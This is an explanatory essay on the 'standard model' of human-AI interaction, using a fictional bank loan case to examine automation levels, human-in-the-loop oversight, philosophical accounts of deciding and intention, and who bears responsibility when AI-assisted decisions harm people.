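# The standard model of human-AI interaction: a human decides, then the action follows

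## What the model says and what it assumes

Human-AI interaction is the study of how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including how a person instructs a system, what the system returns, and what the person does next. Computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers all contribute to the field, and much of what they write assumes the same order of events. The AI supplies information or is available to carry out an instruction, a human decides, and the action follows from that decision.

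"Standard model" is a convenient label for that order of events, not the name of a doctrine. Most authors who rely on it never argue for it. The assumption still matters, because whether an approval screen protects anyone and whether it is fair to blame the person who clicked both depend largely on whether that person decided anything.

### One loan, step by step

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. Software collects data on her income, debts and payment history, and an AI system uses the data to compute a score of 0.72, an estimate of the probability that she will repay. The bank usually lends to applicants who score 0.70 or more. A loan officer opens her file, sees the score and the cut-off, and clicks "approve". The payment software then transfers the money.

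The case is fictional but ordinary. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) list credit assessment, clinical decision support and driver assistance among the areas where AI-assisted decisions are slowly becoming normal. In their division of labour, the AI lets a lender quickly use vast amounts of data, while the human identifies sensitive cases and applies subjective judgment to the risk.

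On the standard model, the officer settles whether the bank lends to this woman when he makes up his mind. The score of 0.72 is a piece of evidence, like her payslip, and he can give it a lot of weight or very little. The cut-off doesn't settle the question either, because he has the authority to turn down someone above it. Once he decides to lend, the click records his decision, the transfer carries it out, and he has to explain himself if the loan goes bad. This account would be the same if a colleague had calculated the score.

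### The AI as adviser and as instrument

The standard model has two forms, and the loan story includes both. In the adviser form, the AI output comes first, then the human decision, then the action. The scoring system has this role because the officer sees its output before he decides. In the instrument form, the human decides first and a machine carries out the decision, as the payment software does.

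People worry about whether an adviser's advice is good and whether the officer can tell, but with an instrument they worry about whether it did what the officer decided and nothing else. The instrument form can include even systems that carry out many steps themselves. Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to take a series of steps towards a goal, without a separate instruction for each step) to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. On the standard model, the traveller has decided to fly, and the agent is a very elaborate way of carrying out that decision.

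In expert work, the AI usually acts as an adviser. It makes a recommendation, and the human makes the final call. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this the dominant paradigm for using predictive AI alongside human experts. Steyvers and Kumar add that the human combines the AI's prediction with her own information in her mind, not through a formula. This makes the outcome a person's decision rather than the result of a calculation to which a person contributed a number.

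### Five assumptions

Spelled out, the model comes to five claims.

1. The matter is settled at one identifiable point. Before the officer makes up his mind the loan is open, and afterwards it is not.
2. That point lies in a human being. The scoring system does not settle the matter, and neither does some combined unit of officer and system.
3. It comes before the action. The money moves because the officer decided to lend. A justification that he thinks up once the transfer is under way would not count.
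4. The AI contributes input or execution, but no part of the deciding. It can change what the officer knows, and it can do what he wants done. The weighing is his.
5. Responsibility attaches at that point. Whoever settled the matter is the person to ask for reasons.

These claims appear together in the loan example, but one can accept some and reject others. A bank whose software pays out every loan scoring above 0.70, with no officer involved, still settles each application at an identifiable point, when the software compares the score with the cut-off. That point doesn't lie in a human, unless one traces it back to whoever chose the cut-off. Someone who agrees that the officer alone decided, but thinks the firm that sold the bank a badly built scoring system should answer for the bad loans, accepts the first four claims and rejects the last.

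An arrangement that Berger and colleagues tested challenges the idea that a decision is made at a single point. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a human and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. In the loan example, the officer would judge the file without seeing the AI's 0.72. Suppose he and the AI both say yes. His verdict takes effect only because the AI's matches it, and he can't know when he gives it whether it will stand. Berger and colleagues can fairly describe this as a procedure in which a human approves the final choice, since at least one human verdict always agrees with the outcome, but no one person settled the matter. The arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets they compared, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Putting the human last is a workflow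 choice that banks and hospitals could make differently.

The claim about input is the hardest of the five to pin down. Advice influences decisions, but a colleague who talks the officer into approving a loan has not made the decision for him. The model therefore allows for a lot of influence, provided the officer still has something left to settle. The word "input" doesn't specify how much influence would be too much.

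### How the model appears in real texts

Technical papers tend to build the standard model into their assumptions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) is a mathematical study of how a decision-maker can learn, over repeated interactions, to make the best use of an AI system. It distinguishes this problem from selective prediction, in which the AI abstains from a case when its confidence is low, and from algorithmic triage, in which a procedure routes some cases to a human and the rest to the AI. In the paper's own setting, "a human makes every decision" and the AI is strictly an assistive tool. This is a legitimate starting point for a proof, but it means the results concern people who make the decisions, and leave open whether people who use such systems actually do.

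In the literature on interaction design, Zhao and Xu (2025) state the model in general terms but apply it only to traditional software without AI. With such software, they write in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, "decision-making lies exclusively with the user". Their example is a spreadsheet, which is purely an instrument because the user specifies every sum and graph and the program only executes the commands. They write that AI systems can make recommendations or decisions without explicit instructions from the user, and they mention financial systems that trade on their own. A few lines later, they assure readers that a human-centred approach to AI keeps humans as the ultimate authority.

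*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) also turns a description of older technology, such as spreadsheets, into a requirement on AI. In its table comparing the two, only humans can initiate an action with older machines, while both sides can with AI systems. Yet one row has a single entry for both kinds of technology: "Humans must be the ultimate decision-makers".

Not everyone uses the word "decision" for what the human does. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats AI systems in general as decision systems and gives "bail is denied" as an example of a decision-support system's output. By that usage, the bank's software had already produced a decision before the officer sat down. This disagreement is partly about words. In the standard model, to decide is to settle an open question about what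 to do, and whether people also call a score a "decision" doesn't show whether that model is right.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that much work on AI ethics makes a similar assumption, taking the options as given and asking how well the person chooses among them. For example, before the officer could choose between "approve" and "refuse", someone had to define creditworthiness as a probability of repayment and decide that 0.70 was high enough.

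### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers who study automation have long made finer distinctions than "the AI advises, the human decides". The classic source, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the work that people and machines share into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

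In the loan example, fetching the applicant's income and payment history is information acquisition, which software does. Turning those records into 0.72 is information analysis, which the AI system does. Choosing whether to lend is decision selection. Transferring the money is action implementation, which software also does. The standard model leaves decision selection to a person but allows any degree of automation in the other three functions.

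The cut-off blurs the division between functions a little. Had the bank shown the officer only the 0.72, he would have had to judge for himself whether that was good enough. Printing 0.70 next to it strongly suggests approval, so some of the selecting has happened before he reads the file. Parasuraman and colleagues note in the paper's abstract that automation does not merely replace human activity but changes it. If automating the analysis changes what the officer does when he selects, then one cannot expect the fourth function to stay the same when the other three are automated.

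A machine can take over a function to different degrees, or levels. The best-known scale has ten levels and dates back to 1970s work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The human does most of the work at the lower levels, and the machine acts with less and less human involvement at the higher ones. The loan is at level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

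In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) place most systems that offer recommendations near the automated end of the range of automation levels. By the time the person sees the case, such a system has already analysed it and selected an answer, so the person's role shifts towards supervision. They think designers often cause this shift unintentionally. The standard model treats an officer who clicks "approve" as having made a decision with some help, but on their account he may instead have inspected a decision the system had already made.

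### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers prefer a different image, a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". They have used both phrases for so many arrangements that the phrases have nearly stopped being useful. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

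The loan officer is a gate because no money moves until he clicks. Suppose the bank reprograms its software so that every loan above 0.70 pays out after ten minutes unless he stops it. He sees the same score and may read just as many files, but he is now a switch. This is the step from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale, where it is one more increment of machine authority. Baum and Laux argue that it is a change of kind.

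If the officer does nothing, the loan is blocked when he acts as a gate but goes ahead when he acts as a switch. As a switch, he has no causal effect on a loan he lets through, but his watching still has some value because he would have stopped a bad one. Baum and Laux also count two looser arrangements as "on the loop". The officer might review last week's loans and ask for a change in the system, or a committee might set lending limits in advance and revise them as results come in. In both arrangements, people shape the process without deciding individual loans.

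A person's role also depends on which process is being considered. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Similarly, the loan officer is in the loop for payment but has no role in producing the score.

The adviser form of the standard model puts the human in the loop, as in Baum and Laux's example of a judge who receives a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend and weighs it together with legal reasoning, knowledge of the case and moral judgment before passing sentence. But a person counts as in the loop whenever the process would produce nothing without them, so an officer who approves every file above 0.70 without reading it also qualifies. Baum and Laux say explicitly that someone who rubber-stamps in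 this way is in the loop but provides no real oversight. If an action requires a human click, the human is necessary to it, but the standard model also assumes that the human decides something.

### What happens and what ought to happen

The sentence "the human decides" combines two claims. The descriptive claim is that people who use AI systems do in fact decide what happens, and the normative claim is that they should. Neither follows from the other. If studies found that loan officers approve whatever clears the cut-off, that would be evidence against the descriptive claim for those officers, but a defender of the normative claim could take the finding as a reason to redesign the screen. A good argument that a human should decide about loans is also no evidence about whether one does.

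The descriptive claim has a weak and a strong reading, which are easily confused. The weak reading is that the procedure gives a human the last word, as the bank's rules do for the officer. That is often true and simple to verify. The strong reading is that the human's judgment settles the matter, which rules cannot guarantee. Berger and colleagues write that AI advice preserves the human's final say but can erode people's ability to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that humans are officially always in the loop with weapons, but that AI reduces what they contribute, for instance in identifying targets, and does so most when speed is crucial.

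The claim that a human should decide rests on more than one reason, and some of these reasons depend on how well AI performs. Steyvers and Kumar, whose article first appeared in 2023, wrote that AI in its current form could not by itself make decisions that were accurate, acceptable and fair. That reason rests partly on performance, so it may weaken as AI improves. They also recognized that where AI is more accurate than the person, the person would do best to follow it every time, which leaves only ethical and legal considerations to justify involving a person. Berger and colleagues opened their 2026 paper by observing that AI matches or beats human performance in some high-stakes domains, including medical diagnosis. They still want a human involved, and the first reason they give is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. This reason holds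 however accurate AI becomes, but it leaves open whether the person who is accountable must also be the one who decides.

Critics of the standard model mostly dispute the strong reading of its descriptive claim, on three grounds. Some argue that the score, the cut-off and the menu of options in the AI output leave the human little to decide. Others argue that human and machine decide together, so the machine's input can't be separated from the decision. Still others argue that much action follows no separate human decision, whether because people act on outputs out of habit or because AI agents take steps that nobody considered one by one.

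## First reason for the model: only a being with intentions can decide

All of these critics have to answer a simple argument. Deciding requires intentions, which the loan officer has and the scoring system lacks, so the decision to lend must be his. The argument rests on a theory of what actions are and a closely matching account of deciding.

### What makes an event an action

A window can open because a gust of wind blew against it, or because a woman wanted to air the room. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues use examples like these to contrast explaining an event by the chain of causes that led to it with explaining it by someone's goal.

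In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that explaining an action by the agent's reason for it is a kind of causal explanation. His work became the basis of the standard theory of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory holds that an event is an intentional action when it is caused in the right way by desires, beliefs and intentions that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. The loan officer clicks "approve" because he wants the bank to make sound loans and believes that this one is sound.

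Davidson's followers insist that a reason must cause an action to explain it, because a person can have a reason and not act on it. Alfred Mele gives an example, which Derk Pereboom retells in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Al has two reasons to mow his lawn in the morning: the time is convenient, and the noise will pay back his sleeping neighbour. If he mows for only one of these reasons, something must make that true, and Mele answers that only one of them caused the mowing. The officer may be in a similar position. He thinks the applicant is a safe bet, and he also knows that nobody gets into trouble for approving a 0.72. Which reason he acted on depends on which one caused his click, which would look the same in either case.

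The theory includes the words "in the right way" because an intention can cause a movement that isn't an action. Suppose the officer intends to approve a very large loan, the thought of the sum makes his hand shake, and his finger lands on the button. His intention caused the click, but he didn't approve anything. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, which *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* defines as one that meets the theory's conditions but produces something that intuitively isn't an action. Philosophers still disagree about how to rule such chains out.

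Davidson first thought that having an intention was just having a suitable desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now think that an intention is something more, a commitment that guides later planning and conduct. The officer may want to lend and believe that he can without yet being committed to doing it. So an AI system could have something like beliefs and desires and still lack intentions.

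### Deciding as the forming of an intention

In *Deciding*, Mele (2003) defends the account of decisions that most of this debate starts from. To decide to do something is to form an intention to do it, in a single momentary mental action. Deliberation may lead up to that action but isn't part of it. The officer might spend ten minutes on the file, but on Mele's account he decides only when he stops asking whether to lend and commits himself.

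Deciding to do something also differs from deciding that something is true. The officer can conclude that the applicant will probably repay and still be undecided about lending, perhaps because the branch has already lent a lot this month. A score of 0.72 is like the conclusion about repayment, in that it doesn't commit anyone to lending.

Mele distinguishes forming an intention from merely acquiring one. When the officer opens the first file of the morning, he intends to open it, but he acquired that intention without wondering whether to. A decision, by contrast, is something a person does, typically in response to uncertainty about what to do.

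This account suits the standard model because it identifies a point before the action at which a person settles the matter. It also lets the person delegate much of the preparation. Pereboom agrees with Mele that settling what to do is an exercise of direct control, unlike gathering evidence or weighing reasons. If so, software could gather all the evidence about the applicant, and even propose how to weigh it, without doing any of the deciding.

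### The argument and its defenders

The argument can be set out in four lines.

1. To decide is to form an intention to do something, for reasons.
2. AI systems form no intentions.
3. So AI systems do not decide.
4. So where an action follows an AI output, the decision is the human's.

The best-known defender of the claim about intentions is the American philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She held that their behaviour meets four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency, but that they fail the fifth because they have no mental states. Even if someone construed them as having some, she argued, they would still lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. She still thought computers were not morally neutral, because people build purposes into them. A scoring system that treats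 some applicants unfairly is therefore open to moral criticism, even though it decides nothing.

An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute combines Johnson's conditions with the causal theory of action. On this view, a moral agent must have internal mental states, including intentions, and those states must cause its outward acts.

In later work, some of it written with Mario Verdicchio, Johnson describes "triadic agency". Fritz and colleagues explain it with the recruitment program that Amazon developed and later abandoned because it discriminated against women. The personnel department wants to select staff efficiently and delegates the task to designers, who build a program that produces the result. All three contribute causally, but only the people act intentionally, so responsibility has to be traced back through users and designers to a person. That person could be whoever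 designed the bank's scoring system rather than the officer, so someone can accept everything Johnson says about computers and still doubt that the decision was the officer's.

Fritz and colleagues go further than Johnson and want to keep the word "agent" for humans. They object that she uses "agency" for people, for computer systems and for the two together, which can cause confusion. They would rather call the system a "factor" or a "cause". They are harsher on Luciano Floridi, who proposed counting a system as an agent if, described at a suitable level of abstraction, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, whatever its mental states. By that test the recruitment program is an agent, and because its selections do moral harm, it is also a moral agent. Fritz and colleagues reply that avalanches and rabid dogs also do harm, but nobody calls them moral agents.

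The reply is effective against Floridi's use of the word "moral", but it gives less support to the argument from intention. Much of the case for reserving "agent" for humans concerns what happens to responsibility if people use the word more broadly, and a rule about words can't show that a system has no intentions. If a future system did have intentions, the rule would only make it harder to say so.

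### Whether AI systems have intentions

The standard theory of action supports the second premise less than it first seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory explains the capacity to act intentionally as having the right functional organization, in which certain mental states would cause certain events in the right way. That description includes nothing about brains or biology, so someone who accepts it needs a separate reason to think that no AI system is organized this way.

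The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the test easier to pass. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, if such predictions work well and often enough, the system is an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has beliefs and desires.

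The two systems in the previous examples differ on this test. Nobody needs the intentional stance to predict the bank's scoring system, and saying that it wants the woman to have her loan doesn't help. The AI agent booking a flight to Lisbon tries another airline if one airline's website is down, and switches if a cheaper fare appears. The easiest way to predict this is to say that it is trying to find the cheapest flight.

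Most defenders of the standard theory are realists and would not accept Dennett's test. They hold that ascribing mental states to something is appropriate only if it really has the right internal states with the right contents, however useful the ascription may be. People readily describe even moving shapes on a screen as wanting things, so the urge to describe something this way is poor evidence by itself that it has mental states.

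List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a compromise. He agrees with the realists that a system's capacities don't depend on how observers see it, but he counts the success of explanations that attribute capacities to the system as evidence that it has them. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour has to mention its goals, that is a reason to believe it has goals, much as successful explanations in physics are a reason to believe in gravity.

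List also gives the realist a test. He calls a mental state a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and with it would also have acted in other, similar circumstances. For the booking agent, one could ask whether it would have chosen another flight if its goal had been the shortest journey, and whether it would still have found the cheapest one if the airlines had listed their fares in a different order. If both answers are yes, the goal explains the booking better than a record of the individual computations does.

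List also has a reply to Johnson's point about freedom. On his account, free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions, and none of these requires an exemption from the laws of nature. Humans, too, are made of parts that have no freedom of their own. List does not claim to have settled whether any current system meets these conditions. But if he is right about the conditions, Johnson can't exclude machines just because they run on algorithms. She would need a more demanding idea of freedom and would have to show that people have it.

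Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest attack on the second premise in *Going Whole Hog*, where they argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. Anything that answers questions, they argue, performs speech acts, which are actions. They add that anything that performs actions has intentions that shape them, and that anything with intentions has the goal of realizing them.

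Cappelen and Dever treat actions as strong evidence of intentions, though not as proof by definition, and say it would take strong evidence on the other side to overturn the inference. They set consciousness aside, and they say the argument doesn't depend on how language models work inside or on functionalism, the theory that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role. People learned that other people have minds without examining neurons, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to demand more for a chatbot. Their reply to those who point to its bizarre mistakes is that children make them too, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

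The argument depends mostly on its opening observation. A realist can agree that a chatbot produces the right words but deny that it answers, if answering means doing something with an intention. In that case, the observation already assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. Cappelen and Dever expect this charge and spend much of the book defending simple observation as the right place to start. But they say little about what the intentions would be. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticizes them for not exploring what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. Not all of Cappelen's collaborators are committed to the view. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write only that "at least one of us" takes talk of AI goals quite literally.

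There is some evidence about internal states, though it mostly concerns beliefs. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed. The 2025 paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* grants that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but finds their beliefs far less stable than those of humans or animals. A change of context easily alters these beliefs, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

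Instability is a bigger problem for intentions than for beliefs. An intention is supposed to keep later conduct on course, and a commitment that disappears when someone rephrases the prompt can hardly do that. Language agents may do better. These systems combine a language model with goals, plans and memories that are stored as text and consulted as the agent acts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have both beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalism, which ties mental states to the detailed internal organization that psychologists find in humans, may be an exception. The paper's conclusion doesn't establish that language agents have intentions in the stronger sense, but a written plan that the agent consults at every step does at least part of what an intention is supposed to do.

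In 1982 Davidson held that only humans have the attitudes that action requires, because having them takes linguistic competence. That criterion excluded dogs, and no computer of the time came close to meeting it. People now dispute whether chatbots really have linguistic competence, and so whether the criterion excludes them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more test results alone are unlikely to end them.

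The second premise is secure for now in the case of the bank's scoring system. Cappelen and Dever's argument doesn't apply to the system, because it holds no conversations, and Dennett's test gives no reason to credit it with intentions. The premise is open to real doubt for AI agents. If the booking agent has intentions, it may have decided between a flight at six and a flight at nine, even though the traveller decided to go to Lisbon.

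### Why it doesn't follow that the human decided

Even if no AI system ever decides anything, it doesn't follow that the officer decided to lend. We must also assume that somebody decided and that nobody but the officer could have. Johnson's search through users and designers already gives reason to doubt that it had to be the officer, and Mele's own distinction gives reason to doubt that anyone decided at all.

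If an agent can acquire an intention without forming it, the officer can intend to approve the loan without having decided to. He sees 0.72 next to 0.70, has no doubt, and finds himself intending to click "approve". The click is intentional because his intention causes it in the normal way. But he never settled whether to approve the loan, because that question was never open for him. The software didn't decide either, by the argument's own premises, and whoever chose the cut-off made no decision about this woman.

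The argument from intention therefore can't establish who decided in a particular case, only that the AI system didn't. If a defender of the standard model stipulated that the officer decides whenever he intentionally approves a loan, they would abandon Mele's account, which gave the model its identifiable moment of decision. It would also be true by definition that the officer decided, however little he thought about the loan.

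### The control problem

Even when someone forms an intention, it isn't obvious that they control which one. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with an example. With six seconds left in a 1987 NBA Finals game, Magic Johnson decided not to take an open shot, and moments later he made a hook shot from much closer. When he took the hook shot, his intention to take it guided his body, and he knew what success would look like. When he decided against the open shot, he had no such guide, only an intention to decide what to do, which didn't favour shooting or waiting.

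Likewise, before the officer decides, he doesn't intend to decide to lend, because if he did, he might as well intend to lend. He intends to decide whether to lend. For Shepherd, control is normally the ability to make one's behaviour match one's intentions. But deciding either way would match the intention to decide whether to lend, so that intention seems unable to steer the officer towards either answer. Shepherd compares this to trying to find one's way by following the footprints one is making, an image he borrows from the philosopher Jenann Ismael.

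Consulting his preferences is not enough for the officer to decide, because deliberation can change them. Shepherd explains this with a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which a person's motivating reasons determine an order of preference among the options, and that order determines the choice. Suppose the officer's only motivating reason is the applicant's steady income, so he prefers to lend. If he notices two missed payments while deliberating, his reasons change, and he may then prefer to refuse. He therefore also needs some control over where his deliberation goes and when it stops.

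A general wish to do what is best doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which option is best. Shepherd also rejects Hugh McCann's proposal that people who decide intend, as part of the act itself, to decide exactly as they do. Shepherd objects that if no earlier attitude explains that intention, how the person controls it is a mystery.

Some philosophers give up the idea that deciding is an action. Galen Strawson suggests that, in most cases at least, the move from reasons to a decision is a reflex, though a "distinctively rational" one, which some people experience as something they do. Wayne Wu, who is open to a similar view, thinks people control their deliberation but that deciding may be only "the automatic culmination of an extended action". On either view, the officer's intention to lend is more like a result of deliberation than a further action.

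PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists key works on mental action by other philosophers on both sides of this disagreement. Andrei Buckareff, like Shepherd, is a critic, and objects that Strawson's account is too restrictive. Pamela Hieronymi is closer to Strawson and Wu, and claims that forming an intention is less than voluntary and so differs from bodily action.

Shepherd's own solution is to treat deliberation as a skill, which he compares to free-form dancing. A dancer swivels her hips at a certain moment without having planned to, but the swivel is still intentional because her intention to dance and her attention to the music produce it together. A person who deliberates likewise uses practised mental moves, such as imagining, comparing, hypothesizing and forming an intention. The officer forms an intention when something he is attending to strikes him as a good enough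 reason to stop deliberating and lend. His general intention to decide triggers this move, and what he recognizes in the plan gives the decision its specific content.

Shepherd also challenges Strawson and Wu. Both accept that deliberation includes real mental actions, so they need a special reason to deny that its last step can be one. Shepherd doubts that a convincing reason exists once the control problem is solved. But his solution leaves room for a reply. The decision gets its content from recognizing that lending is appropriate, and recognizing something seems less like an action than like something that happens to a person who is paying attention. Shepherd has to answer that skilled attention makes it an action, as it does in the dancer's case. That is plausible for an officer who is working through a file, but much less plausible for one who looks only at the score.

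### What follows for an AI adviser

Shepherd argues that an adviser can heavily shape a person's deliberation without taking the decision away. People often can't keep in mind all the desires, promises, needs and commitments that bear on a choice, which he calls practical constraints. In one of his examples, a man buying whole milk has forgotten that he promised his wife he would stop. A reminder from his phone would have improved his deliberation and left the decision with him. A credit system that pointed out the two missed payments to the officer would do the same.

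The same system can also prevent deliberation. Shepherd accepts that acquiring an intention with no prior deliberation is not an intentional action. If the officer has nothing left to wonder about once he sees the score, then on this view he does not decide. A quick click doesn't show that he failed to deliberate, since Shepherd allows that deliberation can be very brief, and the officer may have had a doubt and settled it within two seconds. Taking longer doesn't show that he deliberated either, because he may spend five minutes filling in the form without any doubt.

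Shepherd also describes a case that is awkward for the standard model: sometimes a person deliberates, judges that one option is best, and forms the intention from that judgment with no separate act of deciding. A conscientious bank officer who reads everything and finds the answer clear may therefore not decide in Mele's sense, while a colleague who wavers and then settles on "approve" does. Few banks would prefer the second officer. If a bank wants careful judgment from a human, it should not look for it in the momentary act of forming an intention.

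On Wu's view, an adviser has even more influence over the outcome. If deliberation ends automatically in the intention to lend, the officer can control that intention only by controlling his deliberation. A system that chooses which facts he sees first and prints a cut-off beside the score influences that deliberation, and he has no later moment of free commitment at which to correct for it.

Strawson gives the person an even smaller role. He describes the deliberate part of thinking as mostly setting one's mind to a problem and bringing it back when it wanders. Thoughts may or may not follow. If that is right, a consideration the officer reads on a screen isn't so different from one he remembers, since he didn't produce either at will. He can still keep his mind on the applicant, but a recommendation that appears as soon as he opens the file gives him less reason to do so.

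If Shepherd is right, the officer can exercise control at the final approval screen, when he commits himself, as long as he is paying attention to the case. If Wu is right, the screen gives him control only when it prompts him to go back to the file.

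## Second reason for the model: someone must answer for the action

Suppose a second woman applies to the bank. She scores 0.64, and the same loan officer refuses her. A year later, a journalist discovers that the scoring system marks people down for living in certain postcodes, including hers. The woman wants to know who treated her unfairly, and she can't hold a score responsible.

Complaints like hers motivate the other main argument for the standard model. When an action harms someone, there should be a person who has to answer for it, and the obvious candidate is whoever made the decision before the action.

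### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. People normally excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning, because he lacked control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a vial the factory mislabelled, because she lacked knowledge.

Whether the officer has control depends on more than his having pressed the button. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) summarizes an influential account by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On their view, a responsible person must be able to recognize the relevant reasons and act on them, and the process that led to the action must be the person's own, not the product of something like drugs or brainwashing. The officer therefore has control if he could have spotted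 something in the file that counted against the score and could have acted on it. If he has the files, the time and the authority, he has control even on a day when he refuses everyone below 0.70 without reading their files.

Whether the officer knows what he is doing depends on how one describes the action. He knows that he is refusing a loan. He doesn't know that he is refusing it because of a postcode, or that he is treating the applicant unfairly. All of these descriptions fit the same click, so he may be responsible for the refusal but not for the unfairness. Ignorance doesn't always excuse him, because there are things he should have known. If the bank had warned him about postcodes, for example, he could hardly plead that he had never thought of them.

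"Responsible" also has several meanings, and Kozlovski distinguishes three. The officer is accountable if others can fairly blame or praise him. He is answerable if he is in a position to explain or justify what he did. The refusal is attributable to him if it reflects values he stands for. According to the standard model, the person who settles the matter is the one to ask for reasons. That is a claim about answerability, but much of the debate about AI and responsibility is about blame, and a good argument about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

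### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this is unfair when the machine learns its behaviour, because the people who make and run it cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his point as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

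Suppose the bank removes the officer and lets the software refuse everyone who scores below 0.70. The engineers trained the system on past loans and never told it to use postcodes. The manager who bought it checked that an independent body had certified it. Neither the engineers nor the manager could have foreseen this refusal or had any say in it.

The gap in this case is probably narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. The engineers couldn't predict that the system would mark down this woman, but systems trained on past decisions often pick up stand-ins for race or poverty. That kind of fault is now familiar, so an engineer who didn't test for it was careless. The gap exists only when everyone took reasonable care and somebody was still treated unfairly.

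The standard model is meant to close what remains of the gap in responsibility. If an officer decides each case before the bank acts, then at least one person saw the application, could have ruled otherwise and knew what he was doing. Baum and co-authors (2022), whose paper Kozlovski discusses, defend a version of this argument. They point out that even the best possible system will sometimes treat a person unfairly, and that those who built and bought it may have done nothing wrong. A person who sees each recommendation and can reject it is a better candidate for blame. They want such a candidate because someone who can be blamed has an incentive to be careful, and because a person who suffers discrimination should be able to demand that somebody own up to it. An applicant whom a bank's system marks down differs from a flood victim, who has nobody to blame, because people chose to set that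 system up.

But an officer can fill only part of the gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes how a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles divided the gap into five parts. After an accident, there may be nobody to give a public account, nobody to blame and nobody to pay damages. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm and nobody who makes a habit of taking responsibility for what machines do. The officer can give an account of a refusal and take the blame for it. But the bank or its insurer can pay compensation whether or not an officer looked at the file, so the need for compensation is no reason to have him decide.

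Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher also reports, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if responsibility can be traced to some human, nothing is missing, and if it can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. This doesn't answer the refused applicant's objection. She can accept that nobody is to blame as things stand and still object that the bank chose an arrangement in which nobody would be.

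### A decision someone has to bear

The argument so far depends on something going wrong, but Susienka's version in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) does not. She argues that when a decision affects someone's fundamental interests, especially life or liberty, leaving it to a machine can be an injustice even if human experts agree with the result.

Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight. Bearing that weight means endorsing the judgment for this particular individual, understanding what it will mean for her life, and taking responsibility for it even when it is correct.

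Only a moral agent can do this. Susienka grants that many AI systems are rudimentary agents, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But they have no self-consciousness or emotions, and don't share the vulnerability that lets humans feel compassion for each other. A system could therefore propose the right sentence for a defendant and still fail to give him the respect he deserves.

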